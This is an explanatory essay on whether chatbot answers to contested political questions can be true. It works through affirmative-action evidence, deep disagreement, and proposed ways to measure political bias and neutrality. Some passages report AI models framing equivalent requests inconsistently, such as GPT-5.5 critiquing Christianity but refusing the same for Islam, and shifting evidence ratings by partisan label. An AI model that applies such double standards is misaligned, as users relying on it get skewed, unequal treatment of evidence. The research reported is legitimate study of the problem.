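# Whether chatbot answers to contested political and social questions can count as truth, and who decides what is correct

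## What a contested question asks and how a chatbot answers it

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language, and people now ask it political questions. Some of these are contested, meaning that they are political or social questions on which large groups of people disagree, such as whether the state should restrict abortion or how many immigrants a country should admit. Philosophers, political scientists and the companies that build chatbots disagree about whether an answer to such a question can be true, or only balanced, popular or acceptable to both sides. They also disagree about who has the right to decide.

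Only a minority of people still consult chatbots about politics. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States, the polling centre AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 21 per cent of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May poll of registered voters by the firm Change Research, in which 15 per cent thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 per cent for news articles and 62 per cent for talking to friends, family or colleagues. The two polls used different questions and covered different populations, so comparing their results doesn't show whether chatbot use grew.

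### Four questions inside one

"Should universities use race in admissions?" is a mixed question, meaning that its answer depends on a combination of facts, values and the meaning of a disputed word. For decades, many selective American universities gave an advantage to Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants through affirmative action. California's voters banned the practice at the state's public universities in 1996 through Proposition 209, and the US Supreme Court ended it nationwide in June 2023 in a case against Harvard. Someone who asks the question today may want to know what happened to enrolment after these bans, whether the policy helped the students it favoured, whether it was discrimination, or whether it was fair, and often they want to know all of these.

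Enrolment can be counted. The economist Zachary Bleemer told WSHU (2023), a public radio station, that Black and Hispanic enrolment at Berkeley and UCLA, California's most selective public universities, fell by about 40 per cent in the year after the ban took effect, while less selective campuses saw no net change. At Harvard, the Black share of the entering class fell from 18 per cent in the last year before the Supreme Court's ruling to 14, then 11.5, then 9.3 per cent in autumn 2026 (Muir and Schmitt, *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises*, 2026). Of the 27 elite institutions covered in Bloomberg's *College Racial Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026), 25 had a smaller share of Black freshmen in 2025 than in 2023.

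Accurate enrolment figures can still mislead. Harvard now calculates its percentages from the students who reported their race, and 9 per cent of the latest class did not. If 9.3 per cent of the remaining 91 per cent are Black, the share of the whole class is nearer 8.5 per cent. Princeton's Black share rose from 5 to 8.4 per cent in 2026, while Yale's fell from 12 to 10. The choice of which universities to count matters more than any of these details. The Hechinger Report's *After affirmative action takeaways and puzzles from college admissions data* notes that four-year universities as a whole enrolled more Black and Hispanic students in 2024 than in 2023, even though Black enrolment fell or stayed flat at nearly all of the 85 colleges that accept a quarter of applicants or fewer. The claim that Black and Hispanic enrolment fell after the ruling is therefore roughly right for these selective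 colleges but wrong for four-year universities as a whole. A chatbot could report either trend accurately and leave out the other.

Showing that the ruling *caused* a fall also requires a comparison with places where the ruling changed nothing. FutureEd describes a study that used military academies, which could still consider race when admitting students entering in 2024, and public colleges in states that had already banned the practice. Relative to those two groups, the chance that a Black, Hispanic or Native American student with an SAT score above 1300 would enrol at a highly selective college fell by as much as 10 percentage points that year.

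Whether the favoured students gained or lost is also a factual question, but it is much harder to answer because nobody can observe the same student at two universities. Supporters of affirmative action expected these students to gain from attending a stronger university. Critics proposed the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that students with weaker test scores would do better at a less selective university, among classmates with similar preparation. Researchers have used California's ban to test this hypothesis and have reached opposite conclusions.

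Bleemer (2021), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209*, linked the records of all freshman applicants to the University of California from 1994 to 2002 to their later degrees and wages. He compared Black and Hispanic applicants with white and Asian applicants of similar academic standing, before and after the ban:

$$\text{effect} = (Y^{\text{after}}_{\text{Black, Hispanic}} - Y^{\text{before}}_{\text{Black, Hispanic}}) - (Y^{\text{after}}_{\text{white, Asian}} - Y^{\text{before}}_{\text{white, Asian}})$$

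Here $Y$ is an outcome such as the share of applicants who finish a degree. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed the outcome equally in both groups, such as a good job market. Bleemer found that degree completion fell by 4.3 percentage points among Black and Hispanic applicants in the lowest quarter of academic records. Average wages between ages 24 and 34 fell by 5 per cent across all Black and Hispanic applicants. The mismatch hypothesis predicts that both would rise. But Hispanic applicants account for the loss in wages, and Bleemer found no evidence of a loss among Black applicants.

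Arcidiacono and colleagues (2014) studied the same ban in *Affirmative action and university fit* and found that minority graduation rates rose by 4.35 percentage points. They attribute 18 per cent of the rise, about 0.8 of a point, to a better fit between students and campuses, and 23 to 64 per cent to changes in how universities or students behaved.

This isn't quite a contradiction, because a graduation rate covers only the students who enrolled, and a ban changes who enrols. If applicants with weaker records go elsewhere, the rate can rise without any student having done better. Bleemer argues that earlier work on the same records could not cleanly separate the policy's effect from this change in the student body. His own comparison also has a weakness, because the ban affected white and Asian applicants too, since some of them took the places it opened up. He nonetheless estimates that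 at least 80 per cent of the measured difference comes from changes among Black and Hispanic applicants.

*The Long-Run Impacts of Banning Affirmative Action in US Higher Education* (Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim, 2024) found that bans in several states lowered degree completion, earnings and employment among minority women, mainly Hispanic women. Results for men varied by state, and some estimates suggest gains for Black men. *Affirmative Action and the Quality-Fit Tradeoff*, a review of earlier research by Arcidiacono and Lovenheim, sets out conditions under which affirmative action could help or harm. There is now fairly good evidence that bans hurt Hispanic applicants, but their effect on Black men's earnings remains uncertain. Better data could reduce that uncertainty.

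### A disputed word and a clash of principles

Data can't show whether affirmative action was discrimination, because people disagree about what the word means. VerBruggen (2022), in *Does Affirmative Action Lead to "Mismatch"?*, writes that universities admitted Black and Hispanic students who would have been rejected had they been white or Asian, and that this "constitutes racial discrimination". Someone on the other side can accept that description but reject the label, because they reserve the word for treatment that keeps a group down. Proposition 209 forbids public universities both to discriminate by race and to grant preferential treatment by race, so the ban applies under either meaning.

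The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that disputes like this never end for some words, even if nobody is misusing them. He had in mind words such as "democracy" and "art", which are terms of praise for something complex whose parts people weigh differently. They are still talking about the same thing because they all refer back to a shared model case. "Discrimination" is a term of blame, but it works in much the same way. Everyone agrees that the segregated universities of the American South discriminated. They disagree about whether this was because officials sorted people by race or because they did it to hold Black people down. Once a speaker fixes the meaning, facts can largely settle whether affirmative action is discrimination. The dispute is over which meaning to use, and people care about that because the word carries blame.

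People can agree on every fact and still disagree about what is fair. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, Fogelin (2005) writes that argument depends on shared beliefs, shared preferences and shared ways of resolving disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can settle it by looking it up, because both trust the record book. A deep disagreement arises when the clash is over such background commitments. It need not be heated, and it persists even after both sides have answered all the usual criticisms (bias, vagueness, begging the question) and agreed on the facts. Fogelin's first example is abortion, where people can agree about when a heartbeat begins and still disagree about whether the fetus is a person.

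Fogelin's main example is affirmative action quotas. Critics object that quotas benefit some people who have never suffered from prejudice and disadvantage some who never profited from it. Defenders can accept this and still argue that prejudice harmed people as members of a group, so the claim to redress belongs to the group. The critics assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while the defenders assume that groups can have them against other groups. Fogelin admits that he sees no way to decide between these assumptions.

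Feldman (2005) disagrees in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, arguing that a dispute can end rationally without one side converting the other, since both may find that the balance of reasons obliges them to suspend judgement. This is a fair point about what "resolve" means, but it gives little help to a university that has to admit a class by spring. Fogelin himself warns against overusing the idea of deep disagreement. He does not think such disagreements are common, and he adds that people can argue well or badly even within one. Not everyone who argues about admissions holds the position of one of his two disputants, either. A person who supports racial preferences only because they help the students who get in ought to drop that support if the mismatch hypothesis is right, while someone who thinks that groups are owed redress may not need to.

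Philosophers disagree about whether an answer about fairness can be true in the way that an answer about enrolment can. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, so "racial preferences in admissions are unfair" is true or false even if nobody can prove which. Anti-realists hold that there are no such facts, and that moral claims express attitudes or hold only relative to some standpoint. Claims about enrolment and causal effects are true or false on either view. Inconsistency is also a mistake on either view, and a critic can point it out without any theory of moral truth. For example, a person is inconsistent if they invoke individual rights against racial preferences but forget those rights when a university favours the children of its graduates.

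### When a matter is open

Teachers faced a similar problem long before chatbot developers did. They can steer pupils towards an answer or present rival views without favouring any, and they must decide which approach suits each question. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?*, Hand (2007) defends an epistemic test taken from the philosopher of education Robert Dearden, under which a matter is controversial only if people can hold opposed views on it without going against reason. Hand rejects the broader rule that any matter people disagree about is controversial, because some people deny that the Earth is round. Tes, a magazine for teachers, applies the epistemic test to the Holocaust, on which a teacher would be wrong to stay neutral however many people deny it.

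The two tests differ most sharply over Hand's own example, whether homosexual acts are morally wrong. Large groups of people disagree about the answer, so under the disagreement test the question is controversial and a teacher should stay neutral. Hand examines three arguments that such acts are wrong and finds none of them rationally defensible. Under the epistemic test the question is therefore settled, and a teacher should encourage pupils to believe that the acts are acceptable. A chatbot built on the disagreement test would present both positions, while one built on the epistemic test would tell the user that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality.

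Hand also considers a political test, which treats a moral question as open when the basic rights and liberties the state is committed to give no grounds for or against an answer. He thinks this confuses teaching with force. A school may recommend eating well even though no state should compel people to do it.

The obvious difficulty with the epistemic test is that somebody has to judge what goes against reason. In *Reading Task*, a student guide to Hand's article, Aldridge (2026) calls the test's application to homosexuality a bold move and refers readers to a paper by the philosopher John Finnis for the opposing case. A reader who finds that case defensible will get the opposite result from the same test. Warnick and Smith raise a different objection, that defenders of the test overlook how many dimensions the matter has. Hand maintains his position in *Revisited* (2026), where he surveys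 the objections made since his fuller defence of 2008 and rejects the one he chooses to answer. Some test of this kind still seems unavoidable, because without one any sufficiently large group could turn a settled fact into an open question just by denying it.

The epistemic test gives different results for different parts of the university admissions question. Harvard's enrolment figures are not open, although an answer should include a sentence on the right way to calculate them. The effect on students' later lives is open for now, because economists with access to much the same records defend opposing conclusions. Fairness is open if people can reasonably disagree about whether groups, as well as individuals, have moral claims, and most philosophers would accept that they can. An answer is therefore wrong if it treats the whole question as either settled or a matter of opinion.

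### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns from an enormous quantity of text that developers collect from websites, books and other sources. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model practises predicting each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Court rulings, economists' papers and angry comment threads about affirmative action all go through the same procedure, which rewards accurate prediction of what people wrote, whether or not it is true. The trained model can continue an argument for or against racial preferences, in whichever voice the opening lines suggest.

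The developer then shapes how the model answers through post-training. People write examples of good answers. Human raters, or other models that follow written rules, compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. At this stage, a developer can train the model to decline a political question, set out both sides or take a position.

A model usually receives more than the user's question. The company that runs the service can put system instructions before the question, for example to stay neutral on political topics, and users can often add standing instructions of their own. The model may also search the web, and software then fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. A model that finished its training in the summer of 2026 would have to look up Harvard's figure of 9.3 per cent, which came out in October. The model then writes its answer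 one token at a time, often after some written reasoning. Because it normally picks each token partly at random, the same question can produce different wording, and now and then a different emphasis. Its default answer is the one it gives when nobody has told it which side to take or how to balance the sides.

An early experiment shows how much the later steps matter. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* put 62 political statements to the two models that then powered ChatGPT. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and the older GPT-3.5 on 33. When the researchers insisted on a multiple-choice answer, both models responded directly about 80 per cent of the time. Those models are long out of date, so the figures don't apply to current ones, but the experiment still shows that what looks like a model's opinion may be partly a product of how somebody asked. People make choices at every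 step, from selecting the text to wording the system instructions, which is one reason why Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls true political neutrality impossible.

### What an answer may track

An answer from this process may match the truth, what experts agree on, what most people think, or what the user likes to hear. It hardly matters which of these the developer was aiming at when the question is easy, because they coincide, but on contested questions they differ.

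Truth is the clearest goal when an answer can be checked, as with Harvard's enrolment figures. Questions about the effect on students' lives also have true answers, though nobody fully knows them yet. Questions about fairness have true answers only if moral realism is correct.

Expert consensus is evidence of truth rather than truth itself, and it is good evidence where the experts have methods that work. There is no consensus on the effects of affirmative action, and it is not obvious who the experts on its fairness would be. Political parties cannot take their place. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, contrasts politics with a hard physics quiz, where physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would scatter. American political opinion instead forms two clusters. In a survey of 406 people that Joshi cites, political identity correlated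 at between 0.48 and 0.58 with views on each of nine issues, including abortion, the minimum wage, gun control and affirmative action. Joshi argues that most of these issues have no logical connection, so if one side were right about all of them, the other would have to be reliably *wrong* about several unrelated matters. He can find no believable psychological explanation for that. He allows that one basic mistake can spread across related questions, but these are not closely related. A chatbot whose default answers matched a single party's on all nine issues would deserve the same suspicion.

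Majority opinion is easier to measure because a survey can do it, but someone first has to choose which population to survey. Californian voters in 1996 and American adults in 2026 may give different answers about racial preferences, while what happened to enrolment at Berkeley in 1998 does not depend on which group is surveyed.

User approval is the rating a person gives an answer, and it can differ from whether the person agrees with the answer. An opponent of affirmative action may approve of an answer that does not take their side if it states their reasons properly, and researchers have collected such ratings from both sides of this issue. Post-training often relies on approval ratings, so a model tends to move towards the answers its raters like unless the developer counteracts this. Approval does not simply follow expertise either. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), about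 six in ten American adults said they would be very or extremely likely to treat information as factual if it was based in data, compared with about half if scientists had verified it and about four in ten if an academic institution had.

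## The view that answers should be judged by how they handle evidence

An answer can favour one side because the evidence does. For example, there is fairly good evidence that California's ban on affirmative action lowered the wages of Hispanic applicants, and a chatbot that reports this helps the defenders of racial preferences. To sound balanced, it would have to understate that evidence or find equally strong evidence for the critics, which may not exist. On another question the evidence may favour the critics, but it need not favour each side equally often.

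The political centre also moves. If a party's supporters began to deny Harvard's enrolment figures, an answer that gave those figures would start to look partisan even though neither the answer nor the figures had changed.

David Rozado, a computational social scientist at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, and Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist known for research on forecasting, have turned this idea into a way of measuring bias. They present it in "Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems", a 2026 article in *Theory and Society*, and on the project's Manifund funding page, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*. They object that the White House's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI*, requires both truth-seeking and neutrality without specifying how to measure them or what to do when they conflict. They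 give the example of the flat Earth, where a neutral answer would be inaccurate.

### Lean and bias

Rozado and Tetlock measure a model's viewpoint preference (VP) separately from its epistemic integrity (EI). VP is its tendency to describe one side's people, parties or policies more favourably, whether or not the facts support it. EI is how well it handles evidence, whichever side benefits. EI combines testing hypotheses impartially, weighing evidence fairly, describing other people's perspectives accurately, recalling facts correctly and making well-calibrated forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for instance, about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happen.

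From these two quantities they derive a third, ideological bias (IB):

$$IB = VP \times (1 - EI)$$

A model with the maximum EI of 1 has no ideological bias however far it leans, while at an EI of 0 its whole lean counts as bias. Suppose that VP also runs from 0 to 1. A model with a VP of 0.6 and an EI of 0.9 has an IB of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while a model with a VP of 0.3 and an EI of 0.5 has an IB of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The second model leans half as far but has two and a half times the bias, so someone who simply chose the model that leans less would pick the one that handles evidence worse.

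Other researchers have drawn a similar line between leaning and being biased. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, point out that someone who hates cats isn't biased against them if they dislike all animals equally. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, gave seven models a dozen scales of political ideology. Six scored to the left of their own estimates of a typical American adult, and the seventh, Google's Gemini, showed no measurable lean. The models also ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, which conservatives tend to weigh more heavily than liberals do. Neuman and colleagues object to calling this bias, a word they reserve for prejudiced or distorted thinking, because they think the models simply emphasise different principles. Of the dozen earlier papers they found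 reporting a left lean, eleven used "bias" in the title or abstract.

This is a good argument that a lean need not be a defect, but it gives no reason to think the lean is *right*. Neuman and colleagues suggest that the lean comes from training text by urban, college-educated and Western writers, human raters who reward inclusive language, the ethical theories that Western universities teach, and developers' wish to avoid a backlash. None of these would push a model towards the truth about how a ban affects wages. On one of the scales, a ten-item index from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, ChatGPT chose the liberal option every time, on matters as different as government waste, immigration and homosexuality. Joshi's argument against expecting one party to be right about many unrelated matters applies to this result.

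In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training, on collections of true and false statements. The trained models tended to favour left-leaning political statements. The truth may favour the left on the topics they tested, or the collections may have carried traces of their compilers' politics. A tester can't tell which from the lean alone, and so also has to examine how a model reaches its verdicts.

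### Four ways to measure

Rozado and Tetlock propose four kinds of test. Affinity tests measure VP, and the other three measure parts of EI.

An affinity test checks whether a model responds more favourably to one side. For example, in the version of *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado compared models' text with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, examined their policy recommendations, and measured how warmly they wrote about political figures. Most of the chatbots leaned left, to varying degrees. Rozado and Tetlock now regard affinity as the least conclusive approach, because a model may describe two people differently when they really are different. If one senator has a conviction for fraud and another doesn't, a fair model will write about them differently. A single score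 can also make a model's politics look more coherent than they are. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) distinguishes political bias from a political worldview, which requires a model to take consistent positions across policies.

Turnabout tests avoid the problem of the two senators by holding the evidence fixed. The tester shows a model the same evidence twice, either swapping only the political labels or reversing the result to favour the other side, and checks whether the verdict changes. For example, a study might follow university applicants before and after a ban on affirmative action and find that degree completion fell by 4 percentage points. The tester makes a copy with the same sample and method in which completion rose by 4 points. A model that calls the first study rigorous but faults the second for its comparison group is applying a double standard, and the tester can see this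 without knowing what bans really do.

A closely related method is to swap names. For *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), researchers put different politicians' names into identical sentences in six languages and asked models whether each sentence was positive or negative about the person. They collected nearly 25 million data points. The models' judgements shifted with the politician's alignment, and the size of the shift depended on the language.

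Emulation tests measure whether a model can reproduce each side's arguments without caricature. One example is the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed. As PsyPost's *Can you think like your political opponent* explains, a person passes by arguing for an opposing view well enough to convince someone who holds it. On affirmative action, a model would have to state the case for group redress in a way its defenders recognise, and then do the same for the critics.

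Fidelity tests cover factual recall and forecasting. Forecasting suits political disputes because later events determine the answers, so nobody can know the results when choosing the questions.

### The turnabout experiments

"Beyond Viewpoint Affinity" (2026) reports the results of turnabout tests on thirty language models from Rozado and Tetlock's project. Rozado summarised the results on the Manifund page in spring 2026. In one set of experiments, the models judged mathematical proofs, logical arguments, computer code, academic abstracts, paintings, moral scenarios, court decisions and CVs, while the experimenters varied the politics of the person associated with each item. On average, the models showed a modest asymmetry in favour of the left, which was smaller in more capable models.

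In the other family, the political content was in the evidence or its framing. The models assessed research designs, news articles, policy outcomes, indicators of how well countries were doing, trends over time, the behaviour of protesters, social media posts and data on whether policies worked. The experimenters varied the source, the group or institution named, or which side the result favoured. The asymmetry in favour of the left was larger here, and more capable models did no better than weaker ones.

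So a capable model can mostly ignore how a mathematician votes when it checks a proof, but it may still read a policy evaluation differently when the result helps the other party. The policy case is more worrying for people who ask chatbots about politics, because their questions usually involve politically framed evidence. It also suggests that general progress in AI won't fix the problem on its own.

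The researchers then tried four remedies: telling models to take a centrist position, telling them to be epistemically rigorous, telling them to ignore political cues irrelevant to the task, and letting them reason for longer. Each remedy reduced the measured bias, but none removed it. The researchers had yet to give some of the same tasks to people. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a chatbot's reading of the evidence is more or less consistent than a friend's or a newspaper columnist's.

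Training may achieve more than instructions. Phan and colleagues paired left-coded topics with right-coded ones, such as Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights, and prompted models to argue for and against each. Another model then judged whether the two responses were framed differently, for instance with caveats on only one side. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but refused a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead.

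GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent on consistency of framing, where a higher score means fewer differences. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest among the leading commercial models, at 47.4 per cent. Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a small model whose weights are public, on roughly 500 prompts for consistent framing and 500 for helpfulness. Its consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent, so it hadn't simply learned to hedge or refuse on every topic.

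These scores are weaker evidence of bias than the results of a turnabout test, because Obama and Reagan did different things in office and fair accounts of them need not match. The training also conflicts with Rozado and Tetlock's view. For each topic used to train framing, Phan and colleagues generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and they gave the highest reward for balance to responses midway between the two. Where the evidence favours one side, as it does on Hispanic applicants' wages, a midway response may be less accurate than one of those answers.

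### When a label is itself evidence

A turnabout test assumes that the label shouldn't matter. The philosopher Michele Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that ignoring the source is itself a policy, and often a poor one. People can check a proof line by line, but they have to take many political claims partly on trust, and for those claims it matters who is speaking and what the speaker stands to lose by making them. A conservative institute's argument for a carbon tax gives the listener information that the same argument from an environmental group would not, because the institute is speaking against its expected position.

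The Election Truth Alliance's *Change One Label, Flip the Verdict* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a change in a model's verdict. The advocacy group, which maintains that voting data from the 2024 US election contain anomalies, gave charts to 45 models with and without labels identifying the election. Most models' conclusions changed when the labels identified the data as coming from Georgia in 2024. The group takes this as a sign of bias. But a model told which election the data come from can also draw on what officials, courts and journalists have reported about it, and it would be strange to ignore those reports.

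A similar problem arises when testers reverse a study's result. Bayes' rule describes how new evidence $E$ should change confidence in a claim $H$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side gives the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence. The first term on the right gives the odds beforehand, and the second gives the strength of the evidence. Suppose that earlier research makes it 80 per cent likely that a ban lowers degree completion and 20 per cent likely that it raises it. A new study reports a fall, a result three times as likely if bans lower completion as if they raise it. The odds on a fall go from 4 to 12, a probability of about 92 per cent. Suppose instead that an equally good study reports a rise. The odds on a rise go from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43 per cent.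 A consistent reasoner would therefore accept the first study's conclusion and doubt the second's. The double standard would be to treat the second study as weaker evidence, for example by giving it a strength of 1.5 instead of 3.

In a fair turnabout test, the model therefore has to rate the quality of the evidence separately from the truth of the conclusion. Some tasks in the thirty-model experiments seem close to this. Rozado describes the politically framed evidence as still assessable, and a line on a chart can be read the same way whichever party is in office. With news articles, the outlet's name may be a clue to reliability. Part of the larger asymmetry could therefore be reasonable, since more capable models may have more information about the sources they are judging, but this probably doesn't explain all of it.

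In a preregistered study, models rated the strength of short arguments from 0 to 1, with the same arguments attributed to different sources. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average of 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans and 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were 0.721 for the College Republicans and 0.742 for CODEPINK. A fixed preference for Republicans doesn't explain these results, because it would have produced the same gap both times. Loi thinks the fit between a group and its expected position plausibly explains them, but the study did not isolate it from other differences between the groups, and Loi doesn't conclude that models use labels well.

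An earlier audit shows why this is a problem. An auditor model questioned another model about arguments over Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. When the auditor attributed an argument for keeping the brake to Saskia Esken, a leader of the centre-left SPD, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating from 0.65 to 0.60 because the position seemed inconsistent with the party's. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the brake from 0.65 to 0.75 when the auditor attributed it to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his change of position suggested that the economic problems were severe. The model treated an unexpected position as a reason to lower one rating and raise the other, and it gave no rule for telling the cases apart. Loi wants models to follow explicit rules that apply equally to all sides, and to judge a source's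 credibility separately from the quality of its argument.

A change in an answer's reliability rating doesn't always affect the conclusion. In the non-political experiments in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a label naming the model's own source raised an answer's reliability rating by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a label naming another source. But in the matched cases where the earlier answer was wrong, the models corrected it every time, regardless of its label.

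### What a score of zero leaves out

Under Rozado and Tetlock's formula, a centrist model has no ideological bias however badly it reasons. If VP is 0, IB is 0 whether EI is 0.9 or 0.1, so such a model could misquote every enrolment figure and still count as unbiased.

Models can handle evidence badly without leaning to either side. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports experiments on non-political topics in which models drew conclusions from four sources, so an equal share of influence would be 25 per cent. When one source backed its claim with sound methods and valid statistics, its share reached 77 to 92 per cent in marketing and public health. Mathematically impossible statistics gave it nearly as much influence, and sometimes just as much, though the models partly discounted them on venture capital.

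Rozado and Tetlock anticipate the objection and accept the result. They reply that ideological bias is conceptually independent of epistemic integrity, although the two may be related in practice. This can't be quite right as worded, since EI appears in the formula for bias. They presumably mean that lean and integrity are independent. On that reading, bad reasoning without a lean is a different fault from bias. They also report VP and EI together as a point with two coordinates, so a reader can see that the centrist model has a low EI. The reply works as long as people look at both coordinates, but a regulator or newspaper that wants a single ranking will be tempted to use IB alone.

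The formula also misses a more troubling case, a model that praises politicians of both parties equally but accepts weaker studies when they favour the left. Its VP on an affinity test could be 0, which would make its IB 0 as well, even though a turnabout test would detect its double standard. The model is biased under the definition in the later paper's subtitle, "Measuring Political Bias in LLMs as a Failure of Epistemic Consistency". That definition is better because it identifies bias as the unequal treatment of evidence and doesn't depend on a separate lean score.

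Averaging can hide the same fault. If EI gives equal weight to its five abilities, a model that scores 0.5 on both testing hypotheses and weighing evidence, and 1 on the other three, has an EI of 0.8. With a VP of 0.3, its IB is 0.06, the same as that of the careful model with the strong lean. High scores on abilities such as recalling facts have offset the low scores on the two that turnabout tests examine.

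Even a VP of 0 needs interpreting. Stanford HAI points out that moderate opinions are political positions too, so the midpoint between left and right isn't neutral. A discussion under *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* adds that a perfect middle score could come from consistent centrism, from varied opinions that average out, or from equivocal answers that fall between the two sides.

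### The answer key

Measuring EI also requires someone to decide which answers are correct, but Rozado and Tetlock's tests limit this power. A turnabout test needs no answer key because it compares a model's verdict on one set of evidence with its verdict on the mirrored set. Events show whether forecasts were right, and people who hold a view can judge whether a model has stated it fairly. Only tests of factual recall require someone to write down the right answers in advance.

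Someone still has to use judgment to pick the questions, decide whether two versions of the evidence mirror each other, and set the weight of each ability in the final score. A tester who asked mostly about facts that one party tends to deny could make models sympathetic to the other party look better, even if every answer in the key were correct. The Manifund proposal leaves open who would make these choices.

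Opponents could choose EI questions and weights through adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together so that neither side can dismiss the result as the other's invention. Tetlock's *Vita* (2025) lists several papers on the method. The subtitle of one listed collaboration, on whether conservatives think more rigidly than others, suggests that the method has limits: "The answer depends on the question".

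Questions of value may have no answer key. Suppose a model recalls every enrolment figure, weighs the economists' studies correctly and always concludes that groups have no claim to redress. Its EI is high, so the formula reduces its lean almost to nothing, but skill with wage data doesn't show whether groups have moral claims. A moral realist might reply that careful reasoners are more likely to be right about morality too, but that would need a separate argument. An anti-realist would say there is no moral fact for the model to be right about. Tests can still show whether the model applies its principle consistently and can state the case for redress in terms that supporters would accept.

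## The view that answers should be judged by approval from both sides

People who disagree about whether groups have moral claims can still judge whether an answer treats their own view fairly, even though no answer key can settle the question. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes making their judgements the standard. Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, wants chatbots to give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with equal percentages approving. He calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

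Stray rejects the simpler idea of stopping chatbots from changing anyone's political opinions, because good evidence should change some opinions. If better data confirmed the mismatch hypothesis, for example, a chatbot trained never to shift opinions would have to hide the data from supporters of racial preferences or dispute it.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into a formal rule and tested it in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Drawing on research on mediating conflicts, they argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides trusting the same source. They accept that some AI systems should argue for a cause, but they want there to be several that people on all sides trust.

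### How the rule picks an answer

Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the approval scores that two opposed groups give to an answer $y$. The answer is on the Pareto frontier, $P$, if no other answer would please one group more without pleasing the other less. Among the answers on the frontier, the rule picks the one with the smallest gap between the groups:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

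To get the scores, Stray and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". They counted "strongly disagree" as 0, "disagree" as 0.25, and so on up to 1 for "strongly agree". A score of 0.68 is therefore an average rating a little below "agree" (0.75), not the share of people who approved.

They compared eight kinds of answer. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. The other three came from GPT-5.4, which they told to argue for one side, to argue for the other, and to write a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence or two on the trade-offs. The table gives the average scores over 20 issues. The conservative side means the people who took the more conservative position on an issue, whatever their party.

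| Kind of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier of these averages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | Yes |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | No |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | No |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | No |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | Yes |

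Grok's default answers and the balanced answers both had a gap of only 0.01, but the balanced answers scored 0.08 higher with both sides. A small gap isn't enough, because an answer that annoyed both sides equally would have no gap at all. Being on the frontier isn't enough either. The answers that argued the conservative case are on it because they scored highest with conservatives, at 0.74, but liberals gave them only 0.48. Of the five kinds of answers on the frontier, the balanced ones have the smallest gap.

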